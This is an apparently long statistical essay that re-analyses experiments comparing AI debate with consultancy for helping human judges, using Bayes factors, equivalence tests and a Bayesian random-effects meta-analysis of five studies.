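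The same problem can arise when the prior stays fixed and the experiment grows. This version is **Lindley's paradox**, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, states that if the test statistic is held fixed as the sample grows, the p-value stays the same while the Bayes factor for the null goes to infinity. The two versions are related because, for a fixed *b* ÷ *s*, the closed form depends only on σ₀ ÷ *s*. Making the prior ten times as wide therefore has the same effect as making the standard error one tenth as large.

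If Michael and colleagues had collected 100 times as many judgments and got the same p-value, their log odds ratio would have been 0.065 instead of 0.65, a gain of just over one percentage point. With the moderate prior of 0.5, the Bayes factor would be 2.1 in favour of no effect, although the p-value would still be below 0.05. Neither hypothesis fits this result well, because the estimate is two standard errors from zero but several times smaller than the effects expected under the alternative. A sensible reader would conclude that debate helps by a trivial amount, but could not learn this from the p-value or the Bayes factor.

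A prior that allows only benefits suits people who propose debate because they expect it to help. Dienes recommends a half-normal distribution for directional theories of this kind, with a scale equal to the size of effect the theory leads one to expect. The Bayes factor then equals the two-sided one multiplied by the posterior probability of a benefit and divided by its prior probability. For the human experts this is

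2.25 × 0.954 ÷ 0.5 = 4.3.

The alternative hypothesis no longer puts half its probability on debate being harmful, so a positive estimate supports it more strongly. Recchia and colleagues' small positive gap now favors neither hypothesis, so it is no longer evidence that debate makes no difference.

Bartoš and Wagenmakers' cancer trial shows the risk in such a prior. The trial tested whether an additional drug lengthened disease-free survival, and the estimate of −0.19, with a standard error of 0.08, pointed towards harm. A two-sided standard normal prior gave a Bayes factor of 1.3 for an effect. A prior that allowed only benefits, centred on 0.30, gave a Bayes factor of about 62 for no effect. The second Bayes factor is strong evidence against the predicted benefit, but not strong evidence that the drug did nothing, because neither hypothesis allowed for harm. Someone who reports a directional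 Bayes factor for debate should therefore call it evidence for or against a benefit.

### Is an effect of exactly zero believable?

Critics of this kind of test object that nobody should believe the effect is exactly zero. Debate and consultancy differ in the number of experts, in what they quote and in how long judges spend reading. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the effects of all these differences cancelled exactly. On this view, the hypothesis of no effect is known to be false before anyone collects data, so its Bayes factor is of no interest.

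Defenders reply that some theories do predict zero. Kass and Raftery describe a study of *E. coli* in which the scientists' theory implied that a mutation would be equally common in two cell lines, so the scientists hoped to support the null. Kass and Raftery also point out that a Bayes factor compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, which makes sense even if neither is strictly true. A third reply is that zero stands in for a narrow range. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading the null's probability over a small interval need not materially change the result.

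The first reply does not help much with debate. Debate would make exactly zero difference if judges ignored the arguments and both procedures gave them the same quotations, but that isn't the case. The third reply works well for experiments of this size, as a calculation with an interval can show.

An interval null is the hypothesis that the effect is too small to matter. Its Bayes factor is the posterior odds that the effect lies inside the interval, divided by the prior odds. *baymedr* (2019), an R package for medical trials, explains how this relates to the Savage–Dickey ratio. As the interval narrows to a point, the posterior probability inside it divided by the prior probability approaches the ratio of the two densities at that point. With an interval of log odds ratios from −0.05 to 0.05, or about one percentage point either way, the human-expert data favour a larger effect by 2.3 to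 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 when the null is exactly zero. The GPT-4 sessions favour a negligible effect by 1.7 to 1 instead of 1.6, and Recchia and colleagues' data by 1.8 instead of 1.7. Replacing the exact zero with an interval therefore changes these Bayes factors very little. It would matter in an experiment with a standard error of 0.05 or less, such as the imaginary one with 25,000 judgments.

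An interval of −0.25 to 0.25, or about five points either way, is closer to what a person choosing a procedure would care about. The moderate prior gives effects in this range a probability of 38%. After Recchia and colleagues' data the probability is 68%, and the Bayes factor is

(0.68 ÷ 0.32) ÷ (0.38 ÷ 0.62) = 3.5.

That is twice the Bayes factor for an exact zero, because their estimate of 0.19 is inside the interval. So their experiment provides moderate evidence that arguments for both answers change overall accuracy by no more than a few points. For the GPT-4 sessions, the Bayes factor for the same interval is 2.1. For the human experts, the data favour an effect outside the interval by 2.2 to 1.

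An **equivalence test** uses the same interval without a prior. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin in either direction. Researchers can conclude at the 5% level that the effect is smaller only when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins.

| Comparison | 90% confidence interval for the gap, in points | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
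| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 2 to 19 in favour of debate | No |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 13 for consultancy to 8 for debate | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | 1 against arguments to 9 in favour | No |

Neither null result establishes equivalence. The GPT-4 sessions would do so only if a 13-point difference counted as negligible. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a similar rule, which accepts the null for practical purposes when the 95% credible interval falls inside a "region of practical equivalence". With the moderate prior and a region of ±0.25, this rule leaves all three comparisons undecided.

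Recchia and colleagues' data therefore favour a small effect by 3.5 to 1 but fail an equivalence test for the same range. Passing the test requires data that rule out larger effects, while the Bayes factor measures only how far the data shift the odds. Here they raise the probability that the effect lies within the range from 38% to 68%, which leaves a 32% chance that it lies outside.

Both methods need a margin, the smallest effect that would be of interest. Dienes considers this perhaps the hardest part of a theory's predictions to specify, and prefers Bayes factors because they need only a rough idea of the expected effect. For supervising AI, the margin may be easier to specify than the expected effect. A company can estimate what gain would justify debate's extra cost, but it has little basis for predicting how large the gain will be. An interval with a stated margin therefore seems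 better for deciding whether to use debate.

### The wording of published null results

Non-significant results are often weak evidence for no effect in other fields too. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* re-examined 55 non-significant effects from 12 studies. Only 20% provided evidence for no effect at the usual threshold of 3 to 1, and 76% were inconclusive. The remaining two supported an effect. Brydges and Bielak (2019), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, did the same for 195 non-significant tests in research on ageing and found strong support for the null in fewer than 8%.

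Papers on debate often word a finding differently in the summary and the results. Michael and colleagues report "no difference" with GPT-4 in their introduction, but write in their results section that they "do not detect a significant difference". A Bayes factor of 1.6 fits only the second wording, because it is too weak to show that there is no difference.

Recchia and colleagues report "no overall advantage" for the procedures they tested. This accurately describes their significance tests but doesn't show how large an advantage they might have missed. It also applies only to accuracy and to the probability participants assigned to the right answer. Participants who had seen both arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better; p = 0.006). Shortening the finding to "no difference" would leave out this result, which counts against showing people both arguments.

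The boldest null claim is the title of Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and it has better support than the others. The study tested written arguments on judges who had 90 seconds to search a story. The released data cover 1,472 questions, each with three judges per condition, or about 4,400 judgments in each condition. Judges who saw passages that the writers had quoted were right about 73% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right about 71%. These averages are approximate because they come from accuracies for three types of question.

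If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same worker, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the benefit of the arguments is below one percentage point. Dienes's rule is to reject a theory that predicts a benefit if the whole interval lies below the smallest benefit of interest. With the benefits-only prior, the Bayes factor is about 15 against a benefit. It is this large partly because the estimate is on the harmful side, as in the cancer trial.

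The title is too broad. The comparison separates the effect of the arguments from that of the quotations, and the quotations did help. Judges scored about two to four points higher with both quotations and arguments than with the story alone. Because quotations are central to debate in the later hidden-text experiments, it would be equally fair to say that the two together helped a little. The two sides also wrote independently, with no rebuttals. In their discussion, Parrish and colleagues call the study "not strong evidence against" the broad usefulness of debate.

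Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and concluded that for such questions "debate is not a helpful format". After the second round, judges with little reason to abstain gave 3.5 right answers for every wrong one when they saw arguments, and 4.3 when they did not. When the payments encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, the ratio was 4.9 with or without arguments. The analysis found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy, but its degrees of freedom imply that it compared only 13 judges.

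How strongly this result counts against debate depends on the standard error across judges, which can't be worked out just from knowing that a test was non-significant. Under the weaker incentive, the log odds ratio is −0.20. If its standard error were 0.1, the Bayes factor against a benefit would be 15, as in the first study, but with a standard error of 0.3 it would be only 3.

Two null claims by Carro and colleagues are less secure. The first is that consultancy does not improve accuracy. Of the 34 judges who changed their answer after a consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. Applying the moderate prior to the log of that ratio gives a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favor of no change.

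The other claim is that debate's benefit transfers to related questions. Carro and colleagues infer this from a difference of −0.8 points between judges asked about the debated statement and judges asked about a related one. They call its interval, from −15.0 to +13.3, "wide and centered around zero", but an inconclusive result from a small experiment can look the same. If nothing had transferred and judges had guessed on the related question, the expected difference would have been 57.6 − 50 = 7.6 points, which is well inside the interval. An equivalence test would need a margin of about 13 points to find the two groups equivalent, far more than the benefit that supposedly transferred.

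A Bayes factor for equal accuracy in the two groups is 1.9, but it compares equal accuracy with any difference at all, and the claim about transfer has a more specific alternative. Full transfer predicts the same accuracy on both questions, while no transfer predicts 50% on the new one. If we start from a flat prior for accuracy on the debated question and update it with the 53 right answers out of 92, full transfer predicts the observed 52 out of 89 on the new question about 2.5 times as well as guessing does. This evidence favours transfer about as weakly as Michael and colleagues' evidence favours debate. It comes from the score on the new question, which was somewhat above 50% (p is about 0.14 before correction for multiple tests), and not from the lack of a significant difference between the groups.

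## Pooling a handful of studies

Nobody appears to have published a Bayesian pooling of the five comparisons between debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues review the earlier debate experiments in their October 2026 paper and mention no pooled analysis, so the pooled figures in this section are new calculations. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to decide how far the true effect of debate might vary from one experiment to another, because five estimates contain little information about that.

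### Two sources of scatter

Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, sets out the usual model for this problem. Each study *i* has its own true effect θᵢ, and its estimate *y*ᵢ misses that effect by sampling error with standard error *s*ᵢ. The true effects themselves vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ:

*y*ᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

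Statisticians call this a **random-effects model**. *y*ᵢ is a log odds ratio, μ is the average benefit of debate over consultancy, and τ measures how much that benefit varies between studies.

τ is easier to interpret in terms of accuracy. Suppose μ is 0.4 and judges are right 74% of the time after a consultancy. If τ is 0.2, their accuracy after a debate would be between 74% and 86% in 95% of settings. If τ is 0.5, the range is 61% to 92%, so debate would make judges substantially less accurate in some settings. If τ is 1, the range is 37% to 97%, and knowing the average effect would barely help us predict the effect of any particular use of debate.

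Two simpler analyses are extreme cases of the random-effects model. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, in which all five experiments measure the same effect and their results differ only by chance. Letting τ grow without limit gives no pooling, in which one experiment's result gives no information about another's effect. Values of τ in between give partial pooling.

The model also assumes that the studies are **exchangeable**, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst knows nothing that would predict which study has the larger effect. This is doubtful for debate, because GPT-4 in 2023 was a weaker debater than the humans or the later models. The calculations below make the assumption anyway, and its effect shows in the revised estimate for GPT-4.

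### Standard errors that allow for repeated judges

The corrected standard errors in the next table apply the design effect with a correlation of 0.1, as before. The correction is largest for Khan and colleagues, who collected the most verdicts per judge under each procedure. In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each. Carro and colleagues' standard errors need no correction because each judge saw only one session.

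| Comparison | Log odds ratio | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Share of weight if τ = 0 | Share of weight if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 10% | 18% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 8% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 16% | 20% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 49% | 25% |
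| Carro and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 17% | 21% |

Where the same people judged both procedures, this correction is probably too large, so the right values should lie between the two columns. Many of the same people also judged in both comparisons by Michael and colleagues, but the model treats these as separate studies, which makes the pooled result look slightly more certain than it is.

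### The average effect for a known τ

If τ were known, the posterior for μ would have a simple formula. Sampling error and heterogeneity are independent, so their variances add, and each estimate varies around μ with variance *s*ᵢ² + τ². Its precision, which serves as its weight, is

*w*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (*s*ᵢ² + τ²).

Let the prior for μ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀. Precisions add when normal distributions combine, so the posterior for μ is also normal, with

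mean = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ (1/σ₀² + Σ*w*ᵢ)

variance = 1 ÷ (1/σ₀² + Σ*w*ᵢ).

The prior acts like one more study that found no effect. With the moderate prior used earlier for a single experiment, σ₀ is 0.5 and the prior's precision is 4. For the corrected standard errors and τ = 0, the weights sum to 61.2 and the weighted estimates to 27.4:

27.4 ÷ (4 + 61.2) = 0.42, with a standard deviation of √(1 ÷ 65.2) = 0.12.

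For τ = 0.5, the weights sum to only 13.9 and the weighted estimates to 5.94:

5.94 ÷ (4 + 13.9) = 0.33, with a standard deviation of √(1 ÷ 17.9) = 0.24.

Heterogeneity has doubled the uncertainty. It has also made the weights more equal, because even a precise estimate of one study's effect is only one draw from the distribution of effects. As τ rises from zero to 0.5, the weight of Rahman and colleagues' experiment falls from half the total to a quarter, while the weight of the small GPT-4 comparison doubles.

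### What five estimates reveal about τ

Since τ is unknown, the analysis has to average over its possible values. Each value gets credit for how well it predicted the scatter of the estimates. Integrating μ out of the model gives this likelihood for τ, apart from a constant:

*L*(τ) = √(*w*₁*w*₂…*w*ₖ) × exp{−½[Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ² − (Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ)² ÷ (1/σ₀² + Σ*w*ᵢ)]} ÷ [σ₀√(1/σ₀² + Σ*w*ᵢ)]

The exponential penalises values of τ too small to explain the spread of the estimates, and the weights in front of it penalise values so large that they predict far more spread than occurred. The next table uses the corrected standard errors.

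| τ | Mean of μ | Standard deviation of μ | Likelihood relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The data make a τ of 1 very unlikely. They are about 5 times as likely under no heterogeneity (τ = 0) as under a τ of 0.5, or 4 times with the naive standard errors. They are only 1.5 times as likely under a τ of 0 as under a τ of 0.2, so they barely distinguish those two values.

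Conventional reports often give *I*², the estimated share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. It starts from the weighted sum of squared distances from the pooled estimate:

*Q* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − pooled estimate)², with τ set to 0 in the weights and no prior on μ

*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) ÷ *Q*, or zero if that is negative

Here *k* is the number of studies. With the corrected standard errors, *Q* is 2.7, below the 4 that chance alone would produce on average, so *I*² is 0%. With the naive standard errors, *I*² is 14%. The zero does not prove that the five experiments agree, because about 40% of sets of five experiments like these would give an *I*² of zero even if τ were 0.2.

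The same thing happens in medicine, where many reviews pool even fewer studies. Röver cites surveys of the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, in which the median meta-analysis contained three studies and 57% of heterogeneity estimates were exactly zero. One of those surveys compared the real estimates with simulated ones and concluded that heterogeneity often goes undetected. A conventional analysis that plugs in an estimate of zero treats τ as known to be zero, so its interval is too narrow.

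### Choosing a prior for τ

The prior on τ matters when the data contain so little information about it. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives advice for this situation, with examples of two to five studies. It recommends working out how much studies would differ under a given τ, then choosing a prior that puts most of its probability on believable values. For log odds ratios, it suggests a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.98.

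They support the choice with a classification from the medical literature that calls values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5 reasonable, from 0.5 to 1 fairly high, and above 1 fairly extreme. The half-normal prior gives these ranges probabilities of 52%, 27% and 5%. It also roughly matches a distribution that other researchers fitted to published medical meta-analyses, which has a median of 0.28. Nobody has a comparable record for debate experiments, so using the medical one is a judgment call. Debate experiments differ in tasks, judges and debaters, which might justify a somewhat wider prior.

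Röver and colleagues pool two small trials of a drug against organ rejection in children after liver transplants. The log odds ratios were −2.31 and −1.26, each with a standard error of about 0.6. On their own, these results are compatible with any τ from 0 to 10 or even 20, although a τ of 10 would be absurd. The prior removes the absurd values, which gives the pooled estimate of −1.81 a usable interval, corresponding to odds of rejection between about 5% and 50% of the untreated odds. But the posterior for τ looks almost the same as the prior, so the trials added almost no information about heterogeneity.

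Priors that aim to be uninformative don't escape the problem. A uniform prior on all positive values of τ needs at least three studies to give a proper posterior when the prior on μ is also flat, and it gives a lot of weight to unreasonably large values. The **Jeffreys prior** derives its shape from how much information the data could carry about τ:

*p*(τ) ∝ τ × √(Σ*w*ᵢ²)

The Jeffreys prior works with as few as two studies, but it depends on their standard errors. An analyst who learned that the experiments were larger than expected would therefore have to change their opinion about τ, which measures how much debate's effect varies between settings. Röver mentions this objection, which is hard to answer if a prior is meant to represent knowledge about debate. The Jeffreys prior also gives τ = 0 a density of zero. Röver and colleagues advise against the inverse-gamma distribution, once a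 common choice, because results can depend heavily on its parameters.

With the half-normal prior, the posterior for τ in the debate experiments has a median of 0.16 and a 95% upper limit of 0.53. The prior's upper limit was 0.98, so the five estimates mainly make large values of τ less plausible.

### The pooled estimate

Averaging μ over that posterior for τ gives a mean of 0.39, a standard deviation of 0.17 and a 95% credible interval from 0.04 to 0.71. For judges who are right 74% of the time after a consultancy, the mean corresponds to being right 81% of the time after a debate, with an interval from 75% to 85%. There is a 98% probability that debate helps on average, and a 78% probability that the average gain from the 74% baseline exceeds 5 percentage points.

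The naive standard errors give a similar answer, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Correcting for repeated judges matters less here than it did for Khan and colleagues' result alone, because uncertainty about τ now accounts for part of the spread. A flat prior on μ raises the mean to 0.44.

Two known weaknesses in the inputs have modest effects. If the way Rahman and colleagues selected their debate judges inflated the benefit, so that the true log odds ratio is 0.32 instead of 0.44, the pooled mean falls to 0.35. The groups also differed before anyone heard an argument. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, first answers were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, and subtracting that difference lowers the log odds ratio to 0.37. Carro and colleagues' debate group started behind, and the same subtraction raises their estimate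 from 0.36 to 0.76. Together, these two baseline adjustments raise the pooled mean to about 0.43. If Carro and colleagues' adjusted estimate is instead 0.56, the figure calculated earlier from the rates at which judges switched answers, the adjustments nearly cancel and the mean stays at about 0.4.

A conventional alternative is the **Hartung–Knapp method**, which bases the standard error of the pooled effect on how much the study estimates actually scatter:

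standard error² = *Q* ÷ [(*k* − 1) × Σ*w*ᵢ]

It then uses a *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when there are few studies. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to compare this method with Bayesian intervals based on half-normal priors. Both kinds of interval tended to contain the true effect more often than required, and the Bayesian ones tended to be shorter. Friede and colleagues recommend half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1 for log odds ratios in research on rare diseases, where having only a few small trials is common.

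The debate experiments reverse that usual order. The conventional estimate of τ is zero, so the standard error is √(2.73 ÷ (4 × 61.2)) = 0.106, and the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from 0.15 to 0.74. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior on μ is wider, at 0.08 to 0.79. The five estimates happen to lie closer together than their corrected standard errors predict, which reduces the Hartung–Knapp standard error. A common modification prevents this reduction and gives 0.09 to 0.80, almost the same as the Bayesian interval. Both the Bayesian and Hartung–Knapp methods support an average benefit.

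A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior, so coverage will be lower if effects vary across studies far more than the half-normal prior makes likely.

### Using the counts directly

The random-effects model approximates each study's likelihood by a bell curve. A binomial model avoids this by working with the numbers of right and wrong verdicts:

log odds of a right verdict in study *i* = αᵢ + θᵢ*D*

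*D* is ½ for debate and −½ for consultancy, αᵢ is the study's general level of accuracy, and the θᵢ vary around μ as before. The model needs a prior for every αᵢ, but it works with small counts, including zeros, without adding one half to any count.

For these experiments the gain would be small, because the smallest published count is the 15 wrong verdicts after consultancies with GPT-4. The binomial model also needs the counts for each procedure, and Khan and colleagues report percentages instead. It assumes independent verdicts, so correcting for judges who gave several verdicts would mean adding judge effects, which requires the individual verdicts. The normal model needs only an estimate and a standard error from each study, and an analyst can correct the standard error for repeated judging before pooling. If every team released its data, a single binomial model with effects for judges,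 questions and studies would be better.

### From the average to a single setting

The random-effects model also revises the estimate for each study in the light of the others. For a known τ, study *i*'s own estimate gets a weight of τ² ÷ (τ² + *s*ᵢ²), and the pooled mean gets the rest. The GPT-4 comparison has an estimate of −0.128 and a corrected variance of 0.199. If τ is 0.2, its own result gets 17% of the weight:

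0.167 × (−0.128) + 0.833 × 0.399 = 0.31

If τ is 0.5, it gets 56%:

0.556 × (−0.128) + 0.444 × 0.332 = 0.08

Averaging over τ gives 0.30. The probability that debate with GPT-4 really helped judges is 42% when this experiment is analysed alone with the moderate prior, and 89% when it is analysed with the other four.

This startling revision results from the assumption of exchangeability. The model uses only the facts that four other studies found benefits and that this one was too small to contradict them. It omits GPT-4's repeated quotations and poor lying, which Michael and colleagues gave as reasons to expect little from debate in that case. Anyone who finds their explanation convincing should not accept the 0.30. Shrinkage is easier to defend for the two largest estimates, which have no comparable explanation. Khan and colleagues' result falls from 0.73 to 0.49, and the human-expert result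 from 0.65 to 0.45.

A developer considering debate usually needs to predict its effect in an untested setting. The **predictive distribution** for the true effect in a new study combines uncertainty about the average effect with the heterogeneity between studies. For a known τ, its variance is the posterior variance of μ plus τ². Averaged over τ, it has a mean of 0.39 and a 95% interval from −0.30 to 1.00. For judges who are right 74% of the time after a consultancy, this interval corresponds to an accuracy of 68% to 89% after a debate. The probability of some benefit in a new study is 92%, compared with 98% for the average effect, and the probability of a gain above 5 percentage points is 72%. These figures apply only if the new study resembles the existing ones as much as they resemble each other, so they are not reliable for debates between far more capable systems on questions that no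 human can check.

Röver and colleagues describe another way to see the limit that τ imposes. Infinitely many huge experiments would fix μ exactly but still leave the effect in a new setting uncertain by τ. Collecting (σ₁ ÷ τ)² judgments in the new setting would give equally precise information, where σ₁ is the standard error that a single judgment would have. In the debate experiments σ₁ is about 4.7. The equivalent number of judgments is therefore about 550 if τ is 0.2. If τ is 0.5, it is about 90, fewer than Michael and colleagues collected from human experts alone.

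### Other priors and missing studies

The next table repeats the analysis with other priors on τ, keeping the moderate prior on μ and the corrected standard errors.

| Prior on τ | Mean of μ | Standard deviation | Probability of an average benefit | Probability of a benefit in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 99% | 96% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 98% | 92% |
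| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 97% | 90% |
| Jeffreys | 0.38 | 0.19 | 97% | 88% |

The average hardly changes, but the chance that debate would fail in a new setting rises from 4% in the first row to 12% in the last. Röver and colleagues warn that running many alternative analyses can produce conflicting conclusions with no way to choose between them. They prefer that analysts decide in advance which prior to use and what they will conclude from it. Anyone planning to pool the next round of debate experiments could make both decisions now.

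A pooled estimate can also depend on one influential study. Dropping each comparison in turn gives these results:

| Comparison left out | Mean of μ | Probability of an average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 0.35 | 96% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.32 | 95% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.36 | 95% |
| Carro and colleagues | 0.39 | 97% |

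No single comparison is responsible for the result. Without Khan and colleagues' experiment, which has the largest effect, the average is still 0.32. Dropping Rahman and colleagues' experiment changes the average little despite its large share of the weight, because its estimate is close to the average of the rest. Leaving out one study at a time cannot reveal a fault that all the studies share. For example, if teams were more likely to publish when debate won, every estimate in the pool would be too high.

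### Averaging over models

The normal prior on the average effect μ and the half-normal prior on the heterogeneity τ both give no probability to a value of exactly zero. **Bayesian model-averaged meta-analysis** allows either to be exactly zero. It averages over four models, with and without an average effect and with and without heterogeneity, and weights each by how well it predicted the data. Röver mentions the R package metaBMA, which takes this approach.

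For the models with an effect, the likelihood function *L*(τ) given earlier supplies the ingredients. Without heterogeneity, the probability of the data is *L*(0). With heterogeneity, it is the average of *L*(τ) over the prior on τ. For the models without an effect, μ is fixed at zero and the likelihood simplifies to

*L*₀(τ) = √(*w*₁*w*₂…*w*ₖ) × exp(−½Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ²).

If each model starts with a probability of 25%, the corrected standard errors lead to these posterior probabilities:

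| | No heterogeneity | Heterogeneity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No average effect | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Average effect | 64% | 29% | 93% |

The Bayes factor for an average effect is about 14, the ratio of the unrounded probabilities behind 93% and 7%. Halving the standard deviation of the prior on μ lowers the factor to 11, and doubling it lowers the factor to 9. This is much stronger evidence than the human-expert experiment's 2.25 to 1. The Bayes factor against heterogeneity is only 1.9, so whether debate's effect varies is almost as uncertain as before.

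The combined Bayes factor of 14 averages over models that give very different results. If all five experiments share one true effect, the data favour an effect over none by 77 to 1. If true effects vary, the data favour a non-zero average by only 4.9 to 1, because four positive results out of five could then come from a distribution centred on zero, with debate helping in some settings and hurting in others. The naive standard errors make this gap implausibly wide, at 43,000 to 1 for a shared effect and 7 to 1 for varying effects. Averaging over the models greatly reduces the influence of the standard errors, so correcting them lowers the combined Bayes factor only from 20 to 14.

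The averaging is fair only if it is reasonable to give the models without heterogeneity half of the prior probability. The experiments used different questions, judges and debaters, and it would be strange if debate helped by exactly the same amount in all of them. The best defence is that τ = 0 stands in for variation too small to matter, just as an effect of exactly zero stands in for an effect too small to matter. A reader who rejects that defence should use the Bayes factor of 4.9, which turns even prior odds into an 83% probability of an average effect.

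## Differences in tasks, judges and debaters

The pooled average of 0.39 depends on treating the five comparisons with consultancy as exchangeable. Formally, the prior for the five true effects must stay the same however an analyst shuffles the studies' labels. Every study then has the same expected effect and the same uncertainty, and every pair of studies has the same correlation. In the random-effects model, this correlation comes from the shared average effect μ:

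correlation = σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + τ²)

With a prior standard deviation σ₀ of 0.5 for μ, the correlation is 0.86 if τ is 0.2 and 0.50 if τ is 0.5. The higher the correlation, the more we can learn about debate in one experiment from the results of another.

### Testing the assumption

Studies can be exchangeable even if they differ in every respect, as long as nobody could have predicted which differences would make the effect larger. For example, some studies hide the story from the judge. Two debaters can then reveal evidence from it, but so can a lone consultant, so it is hard to say in advance whether hiding the story should widen debate's lead over consultancy.

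Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get, which suggests that, before they had any results, they expected debating skill to matter. Anyone who shared that expectation could not treat the human-expert and GPT-4 comparisons as exchangeable.

The assumption of equal correlations is also doubtful. The human-expert and GPT-4 comparisons use the same pool of judges, collection of stories and interface, so their true effects should be more alike than those of two unrelated experiments. However, their estimates, 0.65 and −0.13, are among the furthest apart of the five.

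The results cannot show whether the assumption was reasonable, because it concerns what the analyst knew before seeing them. The five estimates vary no more than expected by chance, but their standard errors are 0.2 to 0.4, so substantial differences between studies could easily go undetected.

### Five possible causes

The table lists the features most likely to change debate's advantage.

| Comparison | Hidden text | Debaters | Judges | Opinions at the start | Could judges question debaters? |
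|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Yes | Mostly trained debaters | Same people as the debaters | Almost none | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4 | Same pool | Almost none | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments | 21 chosen from 30, five weeks' practice | Almost none | In one of two versions |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | GPT-4o | 51 chosen from 68 | Yes, half mistaken | Yes |
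| Carro and colleagues | No | Claude Opus 4.5 | Untrained, one session each | Yes, about half mistaken | No |

**Hidden text.** None of these experiments tested debate and consultancy both with and without a hidden text, so with human judges we can only estimate the effect of hiding the text by comparing different studies. Assuming the effects don't vary for any other reason, they average 0.50 in the three hidden-text comparisons and 0.42 in the other two. The difference of 0.07 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.6, which includes both zero and differences larger than debate's average effect.

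Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, tested one set of science questions both with and without a hidden article that explained the answer. Debate beat consultancy on tasks with and without hidden text. Hidden text mattered more for whether debate beat an unaided judge, but that comparison is not pooled here.

**Debater skill.** The comparison between human experts and GPT-4 as debaters is the only within-study test of debater skill with human judges, and its p-value is 0.13. Khan and colleagues ran a much larger test with model judges. They built 20 debaters from four language models and ranked them by how often they persuaded a judge. They found that verdicts were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, so debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as models improve.

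Kenton and colleagues found the same trend for debaters, but it was weaker and appeared mainly on hidden-text tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive without noticeably improving accuracy. The human-judge experiments show no steady trend. In order of the debating model's release, their log odds ratios are −0.13, 0.73, 0.44 and 0.36.

Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly for agreeing with one another, which tends to select accurate judges if most judges are right most of the time. Carro and colleagues accepted anyone on a recruitment platform whose first language was English and who had a 95% approval rate there.

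Inattentive judges could account for much of the gap between these two experiments. Suppose that a fifth of the verdicts in the first had been coin flips:

debate: 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50% = 80.4%

consultancy: 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 50% = 72.4%

The log odds ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.45, close to the estimates from the two later experiments, even though debate would help attentive judges exactly as much as before.

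In Michael and colleagues' experiment, every judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of human debates. This confirms that judges differ in skill, but testing whether skill increases debate's advantage would also require the same judges' results in consultancies.

**Prior beliefs.** Two experiments divided judges by their prior beliefs. Calculated from Carro and colleagues' counts, the log odds ratio for debate against consultancy is 0.52 for judges with a true general belief and 0.42 for those with a false one. Both figures have standard errors above 0.4, so they are indistinguishable. Judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, but every test of this difference gave a p-value above 0.15. Rahman and colleagues found a larger gap between mainstream and sceptical judges, but it was not significant either.

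**Length and interaction.** In Khan and colleagues' experiment, questions from the judge seemed to help only in consultancy. From the rough accuracies estimated earlier, debate's log odds ratio is 0.84 against static consultancy and 0.54 against interactive consultancy. The difference between these two ratios could be due to chance.

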